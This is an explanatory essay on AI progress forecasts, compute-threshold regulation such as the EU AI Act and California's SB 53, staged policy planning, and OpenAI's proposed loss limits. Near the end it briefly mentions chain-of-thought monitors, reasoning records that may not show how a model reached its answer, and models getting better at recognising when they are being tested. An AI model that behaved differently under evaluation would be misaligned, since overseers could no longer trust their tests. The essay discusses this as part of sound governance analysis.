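Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build such agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and they call training on synthetic data a big mistake. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, which continually replaces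 a few rarely used units so the network can keep learning. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

Oak Lab has not yet shown anything close to this. The best results from trial-and-error learning come from games such as Go and Dota 2, where a computer can play thousands of years of practice games and the rules define the winner. Outside games, experience is slow to gather and often comes without a clear reward. Sutton's agents would face both problems, and he rejects the usual remedies of simulated practice and human examples. A forecaster who asked only about data and reward would expect this method to take longer than the other two to produce a broadly useful system. But in 1995 that forecaster would have judged neural networks similarly, because the labelled images they needed did not exist yet.

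### The open bets

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed several months later that it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August that it might be less difficult than it seems. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas went further and expected a satisfying solution in 2026. He said this on the podcast No Priors, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). The publication Transformer collected all four statements.

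With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas looks likely to be wrong on a strict reading, because no developer is known to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights during use without losing earlier abilities. Pathways AI found that in the summer continual learning still meant software feeding text files to a frozen model, and that Claude's version often brought up irrelevant memories. Start-ups are still working on the problem. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes one, Engram, that wants to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights. On a loose reading, Douglas could argue that good notes and long prompts already satisfy many users, and nobody agreed in advance what "satisfying" would mean.

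A workplace test could settle the question. Two copies of a model start the same job. One keeps learning for 60 working days, while researchers replace the other with a fresh copy every morning and give it the same written notes. Both then attempt an older benchmark and 100 new tasks from the job. If the learner completes 70 tasks and the fresh copy 50, the gap is about three standard errors, too large to be likely by chance. The learner would also have to score within a point or so of its original benchmark result, to show that it had not forgotten what it knew.

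| Claimant | Method | Claim | Date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Wei | Training on checkable tasks | AI solves every solvable problem with his five properties | "Next few years" from 2025 | A list of such problems fixed now and reviewed in 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | No particular method | Human level in scientific reasoning before perception and movement | None | Agreed tests of both, such as research problems and housework in unfamiliar homes |
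| Dwarkesh Patel | Continual learning | Unsolved for the next few years | About 2028 | A model that passes the workplace test earlier would prove him wrong |
| Ilya Sutskever | Continual learning | A major obstacle to general intelligence | None | A general AI worker with frozen weights would count against him |
| Dario Amodei | Continual learning | Less difficult than it seems | None | Nothing, as stated |
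| Sholto Douglas | Continual learning | A satisfying solution | End of 2026 | The workplace test, if he accepted it |
| Nathan Lambert | Scaling current systems | Matches human learning without a new algorithm | None | A frozen model with notes that improves at a job as fast as a new employee |
| Yann LeCun | World models | Scaling language models will not reach human level | None | A scaled language model that reached it would prove him wrong |
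| Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | Learning from experience | A trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts | None | A public demonstration with measured power and tests of old skills |

Unlike the others, Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't think anyone needs to invent continual learning. He expects larger versions of current systems to produce something indistinguishable from it. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks models could transform the economy without it.

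The bets matter more if Patel is right than if Lambert is. Suppose two forecasters both give continual learning a 30% chance of working by the end of 2028 and, if it does, give a dependable AI office worker an 80% chance of arriving by then. One agrees with Patel and gives such a worker a 20% chance without continual learning, so the combined forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The other agrees with Lambert and puts that chance at 70%, which gives 0.73. If they learned that continual learning works, the first forecaster would go from 0.38 to 0.80, but the second only from 0.73 to 0.80.

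## What happens to rules built around one method when the method changes?

A rule built around one AI method usually stays in force when developers move to another, but it becomes less accurate at identifying the systems lawmakers meant to cover. Compute thresholds, which apply a legal duty above a set amount of training compute, are the best test case. The EU published its AI Act, which contains a compute threshold, in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Two months later, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model. Thresholds still catch the largest models, but reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. Each proposed remedy would fail under some further change of method.

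### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps) has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A law of July 2026 postponed the Act's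 duties for high-risk systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government has since rescinded the order. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It uses the same threshold and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and modifications. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

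| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Rescinded |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Lawmakers chose training compute partly because a developer can work it out before training begins. A test of the model's abilities could not give a regulator such early notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for many language models: 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Chinchilla this is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the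 Commission expects them to make this estimate before a large pre-training run and to notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold.

All four rules use training compute to gauge capability. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure at present. The EU depends on it less than California does. A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 operations is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California's definition of a frontier model includes a compute threshold, so the law does not cover a model below it, however capable.

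*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could restrain advanced AI, sets out two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training an advanced model has to require a large cluster of chips that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold have to be safe enough to leave alone. Reasoning models make the second condition harder to meet.

### Ord's argument about inference

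Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued in February of that year that the effect on regulation depends on where developers spend inference compute. They can spend it in deployment, while the model works for customers, or inside the company, to train better models. For the first case he offered a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

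His example is a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times more inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations. The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the studies he cites, including the one by Villalobos and Atkinson, which puts the equivalent training compute anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 operations. A regulator who knew how much inference compute a user could buy would therefore still be uncertain about the model's equivalent training compute by a factor of 100. Many techniques stop helping well before inference compute has grown 10,000-fold, so the formula can also overstate the gain.

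If most of the additional compute goes into deployment, access to a capability depends on who can pay for each use. When a model needs 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. High running costs would also slow the spread of a new ability. Stolen weights would be worth less to a thief who wanted to run the model at scale, because they would still have to pay for inference. Operators could spread the work over many smaller data centres, and governments would then learn less by monitoring the largest ones.

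Training-compute thresholds become less effective in this case because the law classifies a model once, while the model's ability varies with how much compute each user gives it. Ord considered adding deployment compute to the total. But a threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and the new total would depend on how each person used the model.

Training thresholds would still work fairly well if developers instead spent the inference compute internally to generate training data. A reasoning model can write many proofs and programs, and the developer can pre-train the next model on the correct ones. Pre-training would then keep growing, and the EU counts the computation spent on privately generated training data, including samples the developer discards.

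Ord also described a faster version, which DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017:

1. A network plays thousands of games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better than it could unaided.
2. DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves that the search chose, so that it plays almost as well without searching.
3. The improved network guides a new search, which finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

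Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days, its network played at roughly professional level without search. If the same cycle of search and training worked for language models, a company could turn expensive reasoning into abilities that are cheap to use. Capabilities would then not arrive slowly and at high cost, as in the first case, and a very capable model could spread as soon as the company released it.

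Such a model would easily exceed the thresholds, but oversight might come too late. Ord warned that the EU's rules require oversight only once a company deploys a model, so its best system could be far ahead of anything outsiders had seen. Officials might not know that progress had sped up, and the public would have no chance to try the model and form a view about it. He therefore wanted companies to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans.

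The law covers internal models somewhat better than this suggests. Under the Commission's FAQ, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. In California, a developer's published safety framework must cover its internal use of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But the state receives only summaries of the risk assessments for these models and keeps those summaries confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Officials may therefore learn about an unreleased model without the public finding out.

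### What has happened since

Events since February 2025 support parts of both cases, with those in 2026 favouring the second more. The cost of the o3 preview and Ord's later analysis of Claude fit the first case, but the price of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles soon fell sharply. Money still matters for the hardest problems. OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof took 880,000 agent-hours, about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

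Training compute is also a better guide to the frontier than Ord feared, because OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall quickly again in early 2026. He had thought pre-training might be stuck near GPT-4's level. His warning about transparency has been more accurate. For example, METR's case for a steady acceleration at Anthropic depended on unreleased models and on evidence that Anthropic largely kept from the public.

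No developer is known to have repeated AlphaGo Zero's cycle with a general language model. Larger training runs, reinforcement learning and AI assistance with research led to the loss of transparency. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so any judgement about which case prevails relies on indirect evidence.

### Weaker claims and more specific gaps

In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference compute threatened to break the strategy of using thresholds. He softened this conclusion in October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing that inference compute complicates the strategy but that governments need not abandon it. Models with a lot of training also benefit from more inference, so the most capable ones will probably still be those with the most compute. He cited xAI's Grok 4 as inconclusive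 evidence that compute used for post-training does less than compute used in deployment. The model used about 10^26 operations for post-training without a clearly large improvement.

He also qualified his point about theft. Someone who wants good answers to only a few dangerous questions can afford to pay a lot for each, so heavy inference would put more models within their reach. The average cost of using a model is therefore a poor guide to this kind of risk.

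*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, describes three gaps in rules based only on training compute. The first is that a model below the threshold can match frontier models if it reasons for long enough. The example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This is good evidence that the threshold missed a strong model, but weaker evidence that longer reasoning made up for less training, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

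The second gap is that tests before release use a fixed amount of inference compute, but customers may later use more. The o3 preview's two scores on ARC-AGI-1 show that the difference can be large. The third gap is that auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they do see may not have produced the answer.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow per call, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. A provider can declare a budget only for a service it runs itself, so models with public weights would need a different kind of disclosure. Records of reasoning are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet ensure.

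Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU, US and UK approaches to training compute all leave out inference. This is true of the EU's threshold, but Ord's report points out that the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, requires them to take inference compute into account when they assess a model. The gap in the EU is therefore mostly in which models the rules cover, since the provider of a covered model should already be testing it with realistic amounts of inference.

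### Should the number go up or down?

The EU threshold is also out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission is not known to have done so by December 2026.

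Two reasonable aims would move a compute threshold in opposite directions. To keep pace with the largest training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023 would have to rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 by 2026. But if algorithmic efficiency in pre-training kept improving about threefold a year, a developer could by then match a 10^25 model of 2023 with 10^25 / 27, or about 4 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold would have to fall to that level to keep covering models of the same ability.

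The two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,500. The higher one fits the Act's wording better, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A government worried about a particular ability, such as writing browser attacks, would need the lower one, because the ability is no less harmful once better models exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this steady fall in required compute the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Raising the threshold reduces the burden on ordinary developers but exempts more models of any given ability.

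### Four replies and what would break them

Defenders of thresholds often describe them as a first filter, in which a regulator uses compute to decide which models to examine and then judges those models by other means. Ansari accepts this role and rejects only the idea that a threshold is enough by itself. The filter can still work if harmless models fall above the threshold, because their providers can contest the classification, but it fails if dangerous models are common below it.

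A learning algorithm as efficient as the human brain would make compute thresholds ineffective as a filter for capable models. By Erdil's estimate, learning everything an adult knows takes about 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. Nobody has such an algorithm, but several of the people betting on continual learning or learning from experience are looking for something like it. Better methods of distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate clusters, would make even runs that use a lot of compute harder for governments to detect. *The Closing Window* notes that monitoring smaller clusters would help but be more difficult and intrusive.

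Lawmakers can also count the compute that developers spend after pre-training. The EU and California largely do this already, and it has become more important as post-training has grown. Counting the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have raised its total only from 3.5 × 10^24 operations to about 3.6 × 10^24, but Grok 4's post-training alone used about ten times the EU threshold. Ord also discusses adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute. He concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

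Continual learning would break this remedy, because training would have no end and each customer's copy could learn something different. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and another company becomes responsible for a modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A year of experience in one office might change what a model can do while using far less compute than that. Research done by AI would also be hard to classify. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", and it is unclear how this exclusion applies when an AI system learns the lesson and designs the next training run.

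Rules can instead place duties on the company. Ord's report suggests that this approach, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out in 2025, may suit cases where the most important work happens out of sight. A company's safety procedures can cover its internal models and research whatever method it uses. SB 53 requires large developers to adopt and publish such procedures, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must also decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. These roles don't depend on how the company trains its models.

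However, a regulator still has to decide which companies to cover. California's company-level duties still depend on the compute threshold, because they apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties also have a separate revenue test of $500 million, but a start-up can have a powerful method long before it earns that much. This approach would therefore break if a new method were cheap enough for a small company to reach the frontier. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants regulators to focus on the few providers of the most capable models. That works as long as those providers are few and well known.

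The last option is to base duties on tested capability, since that is what lawmakers care about. Ord's report recommends assuming a large inference budget in such tests, and adds that the EU's AI Act allows capability-based triggers but SB 53 does not. The Commission has not made this a priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority and criteria for systemic risk among the matters to set aside. Capability tests also give less warning than compute does, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. They cover only abilities that someone has thought to test.

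Capability triggers would fail for large groups of cooperating agents, which companies have begun to use. Caparelli Piochi points out that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and that testing one call at a time misses what the calls achieve together. A regulator could test one agent with a few hundred dollars of computation, as Adamczewski and Bloom's mathematics benchmark does. But repeating the Navier–Stokes effort would take 880,000 agent-hours for one problem, and a regulator has to check many abilities in every new model.

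## How should policy be planned when a trend may break?

Governments usually do best to take cheap, widely useful steps now and decide in advance what evidence would justify stronger ones. In a simple cost comparison, this staged approach does better than either trusting the central forecast or preparing fully for the worst case, over a wide range of probabilities. But it works only if a warning comes in time and someone acts on it. Most early signs of a new AI method appear inside the company developing it, where officials cannot easily see them.

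### Three ways to plan

A government can plan around the central forecast, the future it considers most likely. It might assume that Epoch AI's index will keep rising by about 15 points a year and time its rules to match. This approach takes few resources and is easy to explain, but errors in a growth rate compound. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains from better hardware (1.5), more spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3), and round down. At that rate, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in three years. If the true rate is between fivefold and twentyfold a year, it could grow anywhere from 125-fold to 8,000-fold. The researchers warn that a mean or median forecast may therefore be of little use to decision-makers.

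Preparing early for the worst case means building up staff, defences and legal powers as if a jump in capability were coming. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues set out the usual argument for this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026 by RAND, a US policy research organisation. If AI that can do most valuable work arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early will only have bought expertise and testing facilities sooner than necessary. Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

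In a staged plan, officials begin with a few modest steps. They then watch agreed indicators and keep stronger measures ready in case an indicator crosses a set level, called a trigger.

Staging is a common result of research on decisions under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes deep uncertainty as the condition in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. AI policy seems to qualify, because researchers looking at the same data from Anthropic disagree about what caused its faster progress.

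Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They revise it, often by adding a trigger for changing course, and run the simulations again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

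The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a similar problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may adopt measures that don't work, and those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up sharply.

### A worked example

The table compares the three plans in these three futures. The costs are invented and could be in billions of dollars. Each covers the plan itself and any harm it fails to prevent. The number in brackets is the regret, or how much more the plan costs than the best plan for that future.

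| Plan | Trend continues | Trend slows | Trend jumps | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 2 (0) | 5 (2) | 20 (16) | 16 |
| Early preparation | 8 (6) | 10 (7) | 4 (0) | 7 |
| Staging | 4 (2) | 3 (0) | 9 (5) | 5 |

If the trend jumps, early preparation is the best plan, with a cost of 4. The central plan costs 20, so its regret is 20 − 4 = 16. Staging is the cheapest plan if the trend slows, because the government never pays for the later stages. Whatever the trend does, staging costs at most 5 more than the best plan.

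Regret ignores how likely each future is. If the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the chance of a jump is p, the chance that the trend continues is 0.7 − p. The expected costs are then:

- Central forecast: 2(0.7 − p) + 5 × 0.3 + 20p = 2.9 + 18p
- Early preparation: 8(0.7 − p) + 10 × 0.3 + 4p = 8.6 − 4p
- Staging: 4(0.7 − p) + 3 × 0.3 + 9p = 3.7 + 5p

The central plan costs 2.9 + 18p, staging 3.7 + 5p and early preparation 8.6 − 4p. Staging therefore costs the least when p is between about 6% and 54%. Below that range the central plan costs the least, and above it early preparation does. When p is 20%, the central plan costs 6.5, staging 4.7 and early preparation 7.8.

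Two officials who put the chance of a jump at 10% and 50% can therefore both support staging without settling their disagreement, but they would still have to agree on the costs. If a jump cost 10 under the central plan instead of 20, staging would beat that plan only if the chance of a jump were above about 27%.

### Which futures to plan for

A plan needs more detail than "the trend jumps". In scenario planning, officials write several accounts of how events could unfold and work out what each would require of them, without having to agree on which is most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts in this way. They compare it to planning for a conflict over Taiwan, for which officials need a full plan even if they think it unlikely.

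The European think tank CFG built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. There were 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

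Discarding combinations is risky. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in any future without automated AI research. That one judgement removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. If it is wrong, the scenarios will not help anyone prepare for the futures it excluded.

Most of CFG's questions would still be useful if AI methods changed, because they are about capabilities or politics. The exception is the question of whether anyone has released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations. If a new method needed much less compute, very capable models could be available to everyone while the answer was still no.

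Scenarios and forecasts are also of limited use if they leave out what the government can change. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would help, so they want conditional forecasts. For example, an attack that would do 100 units of damage might have a 20% chance of happening without a testing programme and a 12% chance with it. The programme would then be worth up to 8 units.

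### When a trigger fails

In the example, staging limits the loss in a jump to 9 only if the warning comes before the harm and the government responds. Otherwise, the government loses 20, as it would under the central plan, plus the 2 units it has already spent on staging. If the trigger works with probability q, the expected loss under staging in a jump is 9q + 22(1 − q), or 22 − 13q.

| Chance that the trigger works | Staging is the cheapest plan if the chance of a jump is |
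|---|---|
| 100% | 6% to 54% |
| 75% | 8% to 40% |
| 50% | 12% to 32% |
| 25% | 25% to 26% |

If the trigger works less than about 24% of the time, one of the other plans is always cheaper. A failed trigger also has a regret of 18, which is higher than any regret under the central plan. If there is a 70% chance of a timely warning and a 70% chance that someone acts on it, the trigger works only 49% of the time.

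Flood planners have an easier task than AI policymakers. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the UK's Environment Agency monitors sea level and other indicators, and can put off a final decision on London's future flood barrier until the need is clearer. The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, so the warning can come decades before the harm, whereas an AI company can train a much more capable model within months.

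Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how late a warning can come. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR gave little weight to a staff survey and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially early on. Much of the other evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

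In November METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models behind this finding finished training between July and October. The public therefore learned about the first of them at least three months after it finished training, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

Even a clear warning may not lead to action. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani write that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded to METR's findings by saying the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy. So Anthropic holds the evidence and judges whether it has crossed a threshold that would require it to respond.

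Sarma and colleagues advise treating a crossed threshold as a reason to reassess, rather than as a trigger for an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers had expected to last for years, yet none of these events dramatically changed policy on its own. The group's example thresholds are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Reassessment protects against overreacting to a bad measurement, but it makes it easy to do nothing. A government could make the review automatic and leave the decision open, but set a deadline for it and require a named official to publish the reasons.

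The timing can also differ by policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures triggered when testers first demonstrate a dangerous ability, before any release. They would keep funding research whatever the forecasts, because programmes take years to mature. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, provided that governments have already built the benefit and retraining systems. Acting in stages suits employment policy better than security policy, because job losses usually build up over months or years, while a new way to attack computer networks can do damage within days.

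### Early signals of a method shift

Forecasters can learn little about new methods from the steadiest public signals. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as the most robust evidence and specific dates as the least. They put scaling laws in between, partly because these depend on current approaches continuing. Compute and investment kept growing when reasoning models arrived in 2024, so someone watching only those two trends would have missed the change.

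General measures of capability do show a change in trend, but slowly. After the 2024 change, Epoch AI's index rose about 7 points a year faster than before. If individual models typically fall within 3 or 4 points of the trend line, it takes six months to a year of new releases to tell a steeper trend from a few good models.

| Signal | Who can see it first | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| A new training recipe beats the old one by a margin that grows with compute | The developer's researchers | Only if they publish |
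| Compute moves from pre-training to another use | The developer | Rarely |
| Training loss falls faster than before | The developer | In part, for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Unreleased models score above the trend | The developer and invited testers | In part, months later |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | The developer | Mostly in company summaries |
| Researchers publish papers, change jobs or drop hints | Anyone | Yes, but they are hard to interpret |
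| Too many new models score above a fitted boundary | Anyone with the scores | Yes, after release |
| A model does far better with a large budget than a small one | Anyone who can pay | Yes, after release |
| AI companies' revenue grows faster | The companies and their investors | In part |

Papers and hints are the main early signals available to the public. Noam Brown's public remarks came fourteen months before o1, but he gave no date or score.

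Zhang and colleagues' capability boundaries would make a more precise public alarm. About 2% of new models normally score above a boundary, so if models were independent, five or more out of 50 would do so by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Related models often improve together, so false alarms would be more likely than that. The alarm would confirm a method shift soon after release, which is too late for some security measures but early enough to change a forecast.

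Revenue trends need more careful interpretation. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, making up more of the total relative to OpenAI, which was growing three- to fourfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined growth rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

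Officials can miss even a public signal if they don't use the relevant products. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that the clearest advances of 2025 were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use. The average ChatGPT user saw little difference.

Better access to companies' internal data would help most. Genewein and colleagues call tracking the automation of AI research a relatively modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record this automation in a standard format, but recognise that companies may not want to go first because the figures could invite regulation or damage their reputations. An industry agreement or a legal duty would remove the disadvantage of going first.

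Outside reviewers are a partial substitute. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Even with access, METR found Anthropic's figures hard to interpret. A regulator with the power to demand the unredacted evidence would have the same difficulty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for thinking the acceleration could look larger than it is: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

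### A limit based on training loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an industry-wide trigger in OpenAI's November 2026 post on loss. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reached a specific safety milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate each model and look for flaws in its safety case before anybody first used it.

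Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in 2027, and he doubts that research on monitoring and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) would keep up. He also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make the tests less informative.

One advantage of a loss limit is that developers can predict loss from small runs, so they would know before an expensive run whether it was likely to cross the limit. The limit would also restrain models with dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers a loss limit much better than a limit on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Tenobrus is less sure that loss is exactly the right measure.

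The main weakness of a loss limit is that it misses changes in post-training. A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o1 and o3, whose loss is about the same as GPT-4o's, but stopped GPT-4.5, which scores lower than either on Anthropic's index. A loss limit could also push developers towards methods it does not measure. For example, a company could stop pre-training just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover these methods, but he does not specify them.

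Developers would also need a measure that is comparable across companies. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove most of the distortion from different tokenizers. Differences in training data, such as the share of code, are harder to correct for. An outside body could keep a varied, secret text for all companies to use. Mowshowitz would start more simply, by comparing each company's new models with its earlier ones.

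Choosing the first limit may be the hardest part. Pachocki does not know which new abilities to expect at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a reason to doubt that any particular limit is safe. There may also be little time to negotiate a limit, because at the recent pace that Cotra and colleagues estimated, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

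Support so far comes mainly from OpenAI and people outside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed common limits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Cotra called loss a natural measure to track and base limits on, and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low loss does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, who says companies' scores are not directly comparable. It is unclear whether either was responding to the proposal.

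The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that no other developer had publicly agreed to the limits in the coverage that followed the post. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a specific alternative. Jared Kaplan's reply in December included scores on Anthropic's capability index, where reasoning models stand out. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. A developer that refused could reach the new abilities first while the others waited. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, so developers have no specific terms to accept yet.

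### The case against hedging

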